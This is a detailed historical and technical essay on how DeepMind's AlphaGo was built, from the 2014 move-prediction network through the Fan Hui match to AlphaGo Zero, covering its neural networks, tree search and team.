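Silver's later descriptions of this work are broadly right, but they make the result sound cleaner and more complete than it was. He told Communications of the ACM that he was looking for amateur dan level from networks with "none of the expertise that game engines have always had". The 2014 network had far less of this expertise than a handcrafted program, but it had some. Handwritten code supplied the liberties, captures and outcomes of ladders, and the network's input also included the last five moves, which aren't part of the position.

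This help probably wasn't essential. Maddison and colleagues write that the ladder plane gave only a small benefit and that the results would be similar without it. Another of their experiments supports this. A six-layer network without the planes for ladders, captures, rank and liberties after a move, and given only one recent move, still predicted 49.6% of moves, compared with 51.2% for a six-layer network with all the planes but fewer filters.

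The network in the first paper, which played without search, lost about eight games out of nine to Pachi at 100,000 rollouts. The paper reports no games against people and gives the network no rank. It therefore doesn't establish what Silver said it showed on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that the network reached human dan level and played as well as the best programs that used tree search.

By the available estimates, the network played a little below dan level. Clark and Storkey estimated that Fuego 1.1, with 10 seconds per move, played at about 2 or 3 kyu. DeepMind's network won a third of its games against that version on a faster machine, which suggests a similar grade or slightly lower. These estimates are rough. Silver recalls that a network beat a dan-level player who had joined the team, but that match isn't in the paper, so his claim about dan level rests on his memory.

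Silver also said on the podcast that the goal had been self-play "right from the beginning". The paper contains no reinforcement learning, and the future work that Maddison and colleagues discuss includes search, larger networks and faster GPUs, but not self-play. Clark and Storkey did suggest using reinforcement learning to improve their network. Silver's memory may still be right, since a company may not want to publish its plans, and he had said at the time that the group couldn't release anything beyond the paper.

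The clearest discrepancy is that the first paper deals only with suggesting moves, while Silver told the podcast that it had also shown that predicting the winner was possible. The network's probabilities don't show who is ahead, because they only compare moves within one position and always add up to 100%. If a position has one obvious reply, the network might give that reply 95% whether the position is winning or hopeless. Silver may have been thinking of unpublished experiments, or of the value network that the team trained later.

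Go programmers noticed the gap straight away. In a discussion of the paper by Maddison and colleagues, Detlef Schmicker suggested that networks could probably judge positions too, but that training examples were much easier to find for predicting moves. In January 2015, Jonas Kahn asked whether anyone had tried training a convolutional network to predict the result of the game as a one or a zero, so that its output would be the probability of winning. Darren Cook doubted that this would work as well as predicting moves, since even the best professionals have to count and read ahead to work out the score. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried it.

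## How did a small investigation become a project with twenty authors?

In December 2014, Maddison and colleagues had a network that played a little below dan level and had published no games against people. Ten months later, a much larger group had a program that could beat a professional. Silver traces the change to one game, in which a network playing without search beat a new colleague.

### The bet and Graepel's game

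Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early results surprised the team so much that they made a bet on whether a system based purely on deep learning, with no search, could beat a dan-level human player. Silver, who calls himself an optimist about deep learning, bet that it could. A dan-level player joined the team, played a match against the network and lost.

Silver doesn't name the player, but it was almost certainly Thore Graepel, who joined DeepMind in spring 2015 and lost to the network when he arrived. According to CogX's short biography, *Thore Graepel*, he studied physics in Hamburg, London and Berlin, took a doctorate in machine learning in 2001 and went to Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2003. Three years later he co-wrote the pattern system that predicted 34% of experts' moves, a task at which the network that beat him was much better.

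Graepel's game did settle the bet as Silver words it, because the question was only whether such a win was possible. It is much weaker evidence that the network was as strong as a dan player. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used for the *Nature* paper, the probability of beating an opponent rated d points lower is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of one amateur grade is about 230 rating points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. A network one grade weaker than Graepel would therefore still have beaten him in about one game in five. Silver also doesn't say how much time the players had or which version of the network was playing.

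Better evidence came later in the year, when Silver and colleagues ran a tournament for the *Nature* paper that included a version of AlphaGo with only a policy network and no search. It was rated 1517, between Pachi at 1298 and Zen at 1888. Pachi had reached 2 dan on the KGS server and Zen had reached 6 dan, which puts the bare network at roughly 3 dan, although its rating comes from games against other programs and not against people.

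The date of Graepel's game may also explain why Silver remembers the first paper as showing a network at dan level. If Graepel was the opponent, the game took place at least three months after the paper came out, and the group had probably improved the network by then. Silver may have combined the paper and the game in his memory.

### From a question to a target

After the game, Silver felt that a program would inevitably reach professional and then world-champion level, and he was "rather keen that it would be us that achieved it". He talked many times with Hassabis, who was extremely excited, and they decided to bring more people into the project. The goal was now to beat the world's best players.

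This was less certain at the time than it looks now. On the *Nature* paper's scale, the network alone was still 1,391 points below Fan Hui, so it would be expected to win about one game in 3,000 against him. But Silver had some grounds for confidence. The network had reached this level without looking ahead, and the group knew from its 2014 experiments that a tree search would make it stronger.

The change of aim was also less sudden than Silver's account suggests, since the first paper had already named a strong Go program as the overarching goal. In University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview from March 2016, Maddison said that for two years the team had held players like Lee Sedol "as monuments in our minds", which would go back to about the start of the experiments. He may only have meant that they admired such players, but it seems likely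 that somebody in the group had imagined playing against them long before Graepel arrived. The game changed how much DeepMind was prepared to spend on trying.

Maddison told Haikara that a small-scale project had become an "industrial-scale" one with many researchers and engineers. The hardware used for training changed little. The group trained its network on 50 GPUs in 2014 and again used 50 for each of the main networks in the *Nature* paper. But the hardware used for playing grew from one machine in 2014 to many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in total, for the version that played Fan Hui. People had to write the software that coordinated all these processors on a single search tree.

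### Whiteboards, a leaderboard and new chips

Hurley gives the best description of the daily work, based on interviews with Silver and Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the engineers. In the months before the match with Lee Sedol, Silver spent a lot of time at a whiteboard with a core team of researchers, engineers and Go players. Someone might propose a different neural network, perhaps one that reflected the symmetries of the game. They would then run the code and record the score on an internal leaderboard.

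A result in the *Nature* paper shows why they needed to score whole games. Silver and colleagues tested a policy network somewhat larger than AlphaGo's usual one and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of each position. It predicted human moves more accurately than the usual network and won 69% of the games between them when both played without search.

Although this network was more accurate, the full program won only 5% of games with it against the usual version. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the search could run far fewer of them.

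The team also numbered the program's versions. On a rating chart in the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the program from the *Nature* paper is version 13 and the one that played in Seoul is version 18. If the numbers ran in sequence, the team produced five more versions in the five months between the two matches.

Much of the engineering went into speed. Antonoglou's job included making the networks run efficiently on GPUs and later on TPUs, which were new chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The *Nature* paper mentions only ordinary processors and GPUs, so the team probably did most of the TPU work while preparing for the Seoul match.

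Silver told Hurley that nobody was under pressure to work 100-hour weeks, but that it was hard to stop such an engaged team from putting in the time. Antonoglou said that at that scale "you just do whatever it takes".

### The twenty authors and their tasks

Silver and colleagues divide the work on AlphaGo into five tasks in the contributions statement at the end of their paper. Most of the technical people worked on the search, the networks or both.

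| Task | Authors |
|---|---|
| Designing and building the search | Huang, van den Driessche, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Lanctot, Guez, Graepel, Silver |
| Designing and training the networks | Maddison, Guez, Sifre, Huang, Antonoglou, Panneershelvam, Dieleman, Grewe, Kalchbrenner, Sutskever, Kavukcuoglu, Silver |
| Designing and building the evaluation framework | Schrittwieser, Nham, Huang, Silver |
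| Managing and advising | Silver, Leach, Lillicrap, Graepel, Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis |
| Writing the paper | Silver, Graepel, Guez, Hassabis |

Silver is the only author who worked on all five tasks. Huang worked on all three technical tasks, and a note on the first page gives him and Silver equal credit for the paper. Guez and Graepel each had three tasks. Twelve of the twenty authors had only one, and ten of them worked on a technical task.

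Few of the twenty authors were specialists in computer Go. The paper cites earlier research on the game by only five of them: Silver, Huang, Graepel, Sutskever and Maddison. Silver, Huang and Graepel worked on the search, and each had dealt with a different part of the problem before, Silver with learned value functions, Huang with rollouts in Erica and Graepel with patterns for predicting moves.

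Two others had worked on search outside Go. Marc Lanctot had published a method in 2014 that combined rollout results with a conventional evaluation of the position, an approach similar to AlphaGo's. Arthur Guez had written his doctoral thesis at University College London on planning with tree search, and Silver was one of his supervisors. George van den Driessche and Julian Schrittwieser were engineers, and their work mattered because the search had to coordinate many processors.

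The group that built the networks was larger and had mostly come from deep learning. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Antonoglou had worked with Silver on the Atari network. Laurent Sifre had written a thesis on image recognition, and Nal Kalchbrenner had used convolutional networks to analyse sentences. Sander Dieleman had won a 2014 contest for classifying photographs of galaxies with a network that used their rotational symmetry. This experience was useful for Go, which has the same kind of symmetry. Dominik Grewe's doctorate was on programming GPUs, and Veda Panneershelvam had helped build a system for spreading reinforcement learning across many machines.

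John Nham, who worked only on the evaluation framework, was at Google's headquarters in California, as was Sutskever. The framework was software that played versions of AlphaGo against each other and against other programs, and the team relied on those games to decide which changes to keep.

Three authors are listed only for management, advice or writing. Hassabis managed or advised and also helped write the paper, while Madeleine Leach and Timothy Lillicrap only managed or advised. Lillicrap was a researcher who had studied cognitive science at Toronto, according to Haikara, so the management and advice heading doesn't cover only administrators. The statement doesn't include dates or hours, so an author who spent a few weeks on one network could be listed beside another who worked on it for two years.

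This helps explain why sources disagree about the size of the team. Hurley says the core team had about 12 people at its largest. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, says a 20-person team developed the software. He probably got that number from the list of authors.

Hurley's figure is probably lower than the number of authors because some people worked part-time or only for a while. Maddison was an intern on leave from his doctorate, and Sutskever had left for OpenAI by the time the paper came out. Hurley's figure also refers to the months before the Seoul match, when most of the work in the paper was already finished. Leaving out the managers doesn't explain the difference, because 17 of the 20 authors had a technical task. About 12 people is therefore a fair estimate of the group that worked together every day, while all 20 contributed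 enough to be authors.

Some people who helped are not among the 20 authors. Silver and colleagues thank 13 others by name, including Fan Hui, seven people who reviewed the paper before publication, and the referee of the match. One of the reviewers was Peter Dayan, who had helped train a Go network by temporal-difference learning in 1994.

### The secret match with Fan Hui

By autumn 2015 AlphaGo had run out of useful opponents among computer programs. On a single machine it won 494 of 495 games against them. Silver and colleagues then made it harder by giving the other programs four handicap stones, and it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Professionals had given earlier versions of these two programs the same handicap between 2012 and 2014 and had lost about half the time. (The team's handicap rules were slightly kinder to AlphaGo than the usual ones.)

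These results suggested professional strength, but a program that beats other programs can still have weaknesses that a person would find. Maddison told the University of Toronto that it is hard to know whether such measures are accurate "until you match a computer against a human". The team therefore invited Fan Hui, who had won the previous three European championships, to play the program. Silver and Hassabis write that he had devoted his life to Go since the age of 12.

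Fan went to DeepMind's London office in October. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that only a few spectators watched. Fan chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance, and an independent referee supervised the match. There were two games a day for five days:

- In the formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player in overtime loses a period only by taking longer than 30 seconds over a move.
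- In the informal games, the players had only the three overtime periods, so they had to play quickly from the start.

Both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

| Date | Winner of the formal game | Winner of the informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | AlphaGo, by 2.5 points | Fan Hui |
| 6 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| 7 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| 8 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
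| 9 October | AlphaGo | Fan Hui |

Every game except the first formal one ended with a resignation. AlphaGo resigned both games it lost, because its programmers had set it to resign when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%.

AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. All ten games together give a better idea of how far ahead it was than the formal games alone. Eight wins in ten suggest an 80% chance of winning each game, and at that rate AlphaGo would win a five-game match 5–0 about a third of the time. Silver and colleagues reached a similar estimate by adding all ten games to their tournament results and ignoring the different time limits. This gave the match version of AlphaGo a rating of 3140, compared with 2908 for Fan, which corresponds to about a 79% chance of winning.

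The extra computers probably made a considerable difference. AlphaGo's single-machine version had a rating of 2890, almost level with Fan, and the version running on many machines beat it in 77% of games. By these figures, the additional computing power was worth about one amateur grade, though Koch writes that it improved AlphaGo only marginally.

Fortune (2016) reports that Fan went easy on the program in the first round to give it a chance, and played more fiercely once he started losing. If so, the narrow result of the first game is weak evidence of either player's strength. Fan told *Nature* afterwards, "It's very hard for me, but it's a reality."

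DeepMind kept the result secret for more than three months. The team submitted its paper on 11 November, a month after the last game, and the journal accepted it on 5 January. The public learned of the match when the paper came out at the end of that month.

Fan became an adviser to the team. He played against newer versions of AlphaGo and helped look for weaknesses before the match in Seoul. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, has 17 authors, including Fan and ten of the original twenty.

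Silver says the team had to judge when to challenge a top player from how quickly the program was improving. Outsiders could judge AlphaGo only from the October games. According to the University of Toronto, professionals who studied those games gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee Sedol. Even at 10%, it would win at least four games out of five in only about one match in 2,200. Maddison said that the October games showed how strong AlphaGo had been then, but that the team had no comparable measure of its current strength against a player as good as Lee.

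The team made another informal bet just before the first game in Seoul. Everyone held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. Silver recalls that the answers varied widely. He held up four, because the team had found that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed a "delusion", a misjudgement of the position that lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo won four games and lost one.

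### Where the members were in late 2026

Sutskever was the first of the best-known members to leave, and later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Maddison finished his doctorate and is now on the faculty at the University of Toronto. Antonoglou left DeepMind and co-founded Reflection, which makes AI systems that write code. In 2025, Hurley described him as its chief technology officer.

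Silver stayed at DeepMind until January 2026, when he became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that a friend had registered two months earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding. By September Silver had recruited six people with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues, though none had co-written the AlphaGo paper. The company wants to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, the method Silver had gone to Alberta to study more than twenty years earlier.

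Graepel left DeepMind in summer 2026 and launched Metis Reasoning that October with three co-founders. Constantin (2026) writes in *Metis Reasoning* that the company believes large language models can't be trusted to reason and that making them bigger won't solve this. It proposes an AI whose knowledge is written down for people to inspect, with a confidence level for each item. A separate part of the system would check the evidence before adding anything new.

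The company's founding paper opens with a famous move from AlphaGo's second game against Lee. The policy network, trained on human games, put the probability of a human expert playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Graepel and his co-founders argue that AlphaGo found the move through search and evaluation, and that prediction alone would have missed it.

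## How did the team join neural networks, reinforcement learning and tree search?

The program that beat Fan Hui was a tree search that relied on three trained functions. A fourth, the policy improved through self-play, had played the practice games from which the value network learned, but it did not choose any moves in the match.

| Trained part | What it learned from | Use during play |
|---|---|---|
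| Supervised policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games on KGS | Gives each move a prior |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, another Go server | Plays the rollouts |
| Reinforced policy network | 1.28 million games of self-play | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions from self-play | Predicts the winner |

### Predicting human moves

The first stage was much like the 2014 experiment. The new policy network had 13 layers, nearly all with 192 filters, and learned from the same collection of KGS games. Its input grew from 36 planes to 48. Some of the new planes marked moves that would leave the player's own stones open to capture. The team dropped the planes for the player's rank.

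For a position s in which the human played move a, training changed the weights σ by

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the human's move, and the formula gives the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. If the network gave the move 20%, training raises the move's score in proportion to 1 − 0.20, or 0.80, and lowers each other move's score in proportion to that other move's probability. If the network already gave the human's move 99%, the increase is proportional to only 0.01. This stage took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

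Silver and colleagues report that the network predicted 57.0% of the moves in test games. When Silver and Hassabis announced AlphaGo, they compared this with a previous record of 44%, which was Clark and Storkey's result. But the group's own 2014 network had already reached 55.2%. The 57.0% came from a slow version that averages predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, and this version played badly inside the search. The network that AlphaGo used in play predicted 55.4%, only 0.2 percentage points more than the 2014 network.

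Silver and colleagues also trained networks with fewer input planes, which helps to settle the argument on the Go programmers' mailing list about recent moves. Each network played against AlphaGo's usual policy network, first without search and then with each network inside the full program.

| Input | Moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
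| Stones and recent moves | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| The same, with liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Adding recent moves to the network's input raised its accuracy by seven percentage points, about as much as Silver had guessed in 2014, but made the network only slightly stronger on its own. Adding liberties did not raise its accuracy but improved its play more than recent moves did. When the network was used in the search, however, recent moves more than doubled the win rate. They may have helped more there because much of a search consists of exchanges in which each player answers the last move.

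### A faster policy for rollouts

The policy network needed about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a single rollout of 300 moves would have taken almost a second. The team therefore trained a second, much simpler policy for rollouts. It added up weights for small patterns in the 3 by 3 square around a possible move and in a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last move. A few handwritten features covered common-sense rules of play.

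The rollout policy predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the policy network. Each processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts per second from an empty board.

The rollouts also reused moves from the search. When the search found a promising reply to a local pattern, the program stored it, and the rollouts usually played that reply if the pattern appeared again.

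Silver and Huang had both worked on simulation balancing, which trains rollouts so that their average result is accurate, but AlphaGo didn't use it. Silver and colleagues write that they kept the rollouts fairly simple and evaluated positions more directly, with the value network.

### Improving the policy by self-play

The reinforced policy network began as an exact copy of the supervised one. The team then trained it in rounds:

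1. The current network played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, which the program picked at random from a pool.
2. The rules determined the winner of each game. Every move in the game received the result z, which was +1 if the player who made it won and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training adjusted the weights ρ by Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ.
4. After every 500 rounds, the current network joined the pool of opponents.

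The update is the supervised one multiplied by z, so a loss reverses its direction. Ronald Williams published this rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Playing against a mixture of older versions kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

Once the team had a value network, they ran this stage again and replaced z with z − v(s), where v(s) was the predicted result. If v(s) was 0.9, meaning the network was expected to win, the multiplier was 0.1 after a win and −1.9 after a loss. This gave surprising results more weight in training and made the policy slightly stronger.

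After 10,000 rounds, which took a day on 50 GPUs, the reinforced network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 2014 network had won 11% against Pachi at that setting.

### Why the value network memorised human games

The value network had nearly the same structure as the policy networks, but its output was a single number between −1 and +1. Training moved this prediction towards the result of the game:

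Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) × ∂v(s) / ∂θ

Training used the final result of each game as the target, whereas temporal-difference learning would have used the network's own next prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the error was 0.8, and training raised the prediction.

The team first trained the network to predict the winner from positions in the KGS games. Each game supplied about 180 positions on average. Consecutive positions differ by only one stone, and all positions in a game share the same result. The network could therefore reduce its error by learning to recognise a game, perhaps from an unusual arrangement in one corner, and outputting its memorised result, which doesn't help with new games. Move prediction is less prone to this problem because each position is paired with its own move.

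The mean squared error, the average of (z − v)², was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on the test games, which is evidence that the network had memorised the training games.

It is less clear how bad 0.37 was, because the 2016 paper doesn't give the scale of its errors. Without any scaling, a network that always predicted an even game would have an error of 1, since every result is +1 or −1. But in 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues listed the same two figures in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* beside errors that they had divided by four. If 0.37 is on that scale, it is worse than the 0.25 that a network would get by always predicting an even game.

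The team's solution was to take only one position from each game, which required far more games than people had recorded. They generated 30 million by self-play:

1. The program picked a random move number, U, between 1 and 450.
2. The supervised policy played both sides up to the move before U.
3. The program played move U completely at random from the legal moves.
4. The reinforced policy played both sides from there to the end.
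5. The program kept the position just after the random move, together with the result.

The supervised policy and the random move made the positions more varied. The reinforced policy played every move after the stored position, so the network learned to predict who would win if that policy played both sides. The reinforced policy was the strongest the team had, though still far from perfect. The error was now 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on the test data, so the network was memorising very little.

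The group later found that human games could also be used to train a network to predict results. In 2017 they trained a single network to predict both the human's move and the result, with the result given a hundredth of the move's weight in training. Silver and colleagues report errors in predicting the result of 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess. Learning to predict moves probably gave the network useful knowledge of the board, while the low weight on results left little to gain from memorising them.

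The 2015 value network was also fast for its accuracy. On positions from human games, one evaluation was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It came close to the average of 100 rollouts with the reinforced network, using 15,000 times less computation. (That is the saving one would expect if each of those 100 games lasted another 150 moves.)

When the paper came out, Coulom (2016) wrote in *Game Over*, a message to the mailing list for Go programmers, that the value network was the paper's most original idea. With this network, the team answered the half of Silver's research question that the 2014 paper had left open. It learned one evaluation function for the whole game, which Silver had suggested in his thesis might be futile.

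### The search rule

AlphaGo's search repeated the usual steps of Monte Carlo tree search, but it used the supervised policy network to decide which moves to explore. At each position in the tree, it selected the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P is the move's prior. N, n and c have the same roles as in UCT. The bonus still shrinks as the program tries a move more often, but it is also proportional to the prior.

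Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 simulations, so that √N = 10.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.55 + 0.10 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.57 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.50 + 0.60 × 10 / 41 ≈ 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 + 0.02 × 10 / 1 = 0.20 |

The program tries B next. In the earlier UCT example, two moves with the same averages and visits as A and B had almost equal scores, because UCT scores a move using only its results so far. Here the policy network gives B a much higher probability, so B gets more simulations even though A has the better average.

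AlphaGo can put off trying C, whereas UCT would have tried it before returning to any other move. In AlphaGo, an unvisited move starts with a Q of 0, which means an even game on the scale from −1 to +1, and its bonus depends on its prior. C's score grows with √N and would take about 750 simulations to reach 0.55, A's current average. Putting off moves like C saves a great deal of work, because a typical position has 250 legal moves.

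AlphaGo used c = 5 against Fan Hui, which made it explore more. With that value, the scores would be 0.63 for A, 1.23 for B and 1.00 for C. If B's average stayed at 0.50, the program would try C after another 16 simulations of B.

The rule came from earlier work on computer Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Christopher D. Rosin*, Rosin, who wrote the Go program Greenpeep, devised a version of UCT with predictions, and AlphaGo used a variation of it. Rosin's paper *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* describes the general problem in terms of a gambler choosing among slot machines. A predictor points out machines that may be good, but it can be wrong, so the gambler still has to explore.

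### Evaluating a position in two ways

When a simulation reached the edge of the stored tree, the program evaluated the position there both with the value network and with one rollout. It combined the network's prediction v and the rollout's result z into

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gave the value network's prediction and the rollout's result equal weight. If the value network predicted +0.6 but the player lost the rollout, V would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. One rollout is a very noisy estimate, but Q averages the values from all the simulations through a move, so much of the noise cancels out.

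At the end of the search, the program played the move with the most simulations. If a different move had the highest average value, it searched for longer before deciding. It kept the part of the tree below the move it had played and continued searching while the opponent was thinking.

As in the 2014 program, the networks were too slow for the search to wait for them. The earlier program had sent positions to the GPU in batches of 128, whereas AlphaGo sent them one at a time to get each result sooner. Until the policy network's output arrived, the search used temporary priors from a fast policy based on patterns. AlphaGo normally added a position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and it adjusted this threshold so that the GPUs could keep up.

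The search also ran 40 threads on the same tree at once, and they could all have followed the same promising line. To spread them out, the program counted three "virtual losses" against each move that a thread was exploring and removed them when the thread finished.

AlphaGo left out some methods that most Go programs used. One was RAVE, which had more than doubled MoGo's win rate against GnuGo. Silver and colleagues found that RAVE no longer seemed to help when the search used priors from the policy network. AlphaGo also had no opening book.

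### Why the weaker policy made the better prior

The reinforced policy network easily beat the supervised one when both played without search, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the supervised network's move probabilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They don't give figures for this comparison or test the explanation.

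Such concentration could harm the search because of how the search rule scores moves. An unvisited move's score is c × P × √N, so a move with a prior of 1% needs 900 times as many simulations as one with a prior of 30% to reach the same score. If the reinforced network put nearly all of its probability on one wrong move, the search might not get to the right one in time. A policy that plays without search has only one chance to choose, so spreading its probability over several moves doesn't help it in the same way.

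The value network, however, worked better in AlphaGo when it was trained on the reinforced policy's games than when it was trained on the supervised policy's games. Reinforcement learning therefore improved AlphaGo's estimates of who was winning, while its move suggestions still came from the supervised policy, which was trained to imitate people.

### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and measured the effect in a tournament. Every version had five seconds per move on a single machine.

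| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |

(The versions that searched without the policy network used priors from the fast pattern-based policy.)

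The version of AlphaGo with no neural networks was much weaker than Crazy Stone, which had a rating of 1929, so AlphaGo's lead over other programs didn't come from a better conventional search. With the policy and value networks but no rollouts, AlphaGo was already stronger than any earlier program.

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by only 474. This is a little surprising, since Hassabis called the value network the core of the breakthrough. The version that evaluated positions only by rollouts also won 61% of its games against the version that used only the value network.

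Rollouts and the value network both evaluate positions, so if one is removed, the other can partly replace it. They also make different mistakes. The value network predicts the result between strong players but can misjudge a position. A rollout plays the game to the end and scores it exactly, though the moves it plays are weak. The version of AlphaGo that averaged the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

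### The tournament and the hardware

Judging by the win rates against each program, AlphaGo's single loss in 495 games was to Zen. But the single-machine AlphaGo had more hardware than its opponents, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and Zen used 8, both without GPUs. Each program had the best configuration it could use on the same type of machine.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware, at two seconds per move.

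| GPUs | CPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

With one GPU and less time per move, AlphaGo was still rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which meant it could be expected to win about 81% of their games. The second GPU added 557 points, but going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. One machine held the whole search tree, and the others ran the rollouts and the networks.

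AlphaGo needed all this hardware because each evaluation took a lot of computation. It examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### Where the parts came from

The team took most of AlphaGo's search from earlier Go programs and most of its self-play learning from reinforcement learning, and used deep networks to connect the two.

| Part | Origin |
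|---|---|
| Tree search, rollouts and small patterns | Go programs since 2006 |
| Priors that guide the tree | Go programs, including MoGo and Crazy Stone |
| Many threads on one tree | Parallel search, including work by Fuego's developers |
| More thinking time in the middle of the game | Huang's work with Coulom and Lin |
| A policy trained on human moves | Go programs, with deep networks from image recognition |
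| A policy improved by self-play | Reinforcement learning, now with a deep network |
| A value network trained on self-play | Deep reinforcement learning, after smaller networks in Go and backgammon |
| A value function in place of the rest of a rollout | Backgammon and Scrabble programs |

Before AlphaGo, NeuroGo and RLGO had learned value functions from self-play, and MoGo's developers had tried using RLGO's value function as a prior. AlphaGo instead used its value network to evaluate positions at the edge of the search tree, so the network's predictions affected the result of every simulation.

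### AlphaGo Zero as a test

With AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, DeepMind tested how many of these parts the program needed. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new version used no human games, rollouts, handmade input features or separate policy and value networks. A single network took in the stones from the last eight positions and produced both the move probabilities p and the predicted result v.

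Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the idea of training a program by self-play alone came to him on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee Sedol, but that the team was too busy preparing for the match to try it. He put the chance that such a program would play as well as the earlier ones at about 50%. He also saw self-play as a remedy for AlphaGo's "delusions", because a program that keeps losing from positions it evaluates as winning can correct those evaluations.

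Training began with random weights and repeated three steps:

1. The program played games against itself, using a tree search with 1,600 simulations for each move. The network supplied the priors and evaluated the positions.
2. Training moved p towards π, the share of the simulations that the search had given to each move, and moved v towards the final result z.
3. If the new network won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it took over the self-play.

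The quantity that training minimised was

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π, and the third penalizes large weights. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% but the search used 60% of its simulations on it, training raised that probability towards 60%. A search normally chooses better moves than the network that guides it, so imitating the search improved the network, which made the next search stronger.

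The policy trained by reinforcement learning in 2015 had learned only from who won each game. AlphaGo Zero's policy had a separate target for each position, which often gave weight to several moves. This may be why AlphaGo Zero's self-taught policy worked as a prior for the tree search when the 2015 one had not.

Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours of self-play, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's TPU chips, while the earlier version used 48. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports the computer scientist Satinder Singh's view that reinforcement learning can produce much stronger programs than methods built on human knowledge.

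The result shows that human games and rollouts weren't necessary. It is weaker evidence that they were holding the program back, because the team had also changed several other things, including the type of network. In a separate test, the team trained different network designs on the same self-play games. Replacing the old convolutional design with a residual network, in which some connections skip over layers, added more than 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis nonetheless give most of the credit to the new training algorithm.

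Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the human games. In the first, the team trained the same type of network to imitate moves from KGS. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero passed it within 24 hours. The imitating network still predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaGo Zero had become stronger while playing less like a person.

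The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept the rollouts and handmade features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The match doesn't show which of the three differences mattered, or how much of the winning margin came from the larger network or longer training.

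The team may have been moving away from rollouts for a more practical reason. In *Paper*, a forum post about a later DeepMind paper on tuning AlphaGo's settings automatically, Uberdude says the tuning results favored using the value network alone. Uberdude had only skimmed the paper, but the account is plausible because rollouts, though worth 713 points in 2015, would have become less useful as the value network improved.

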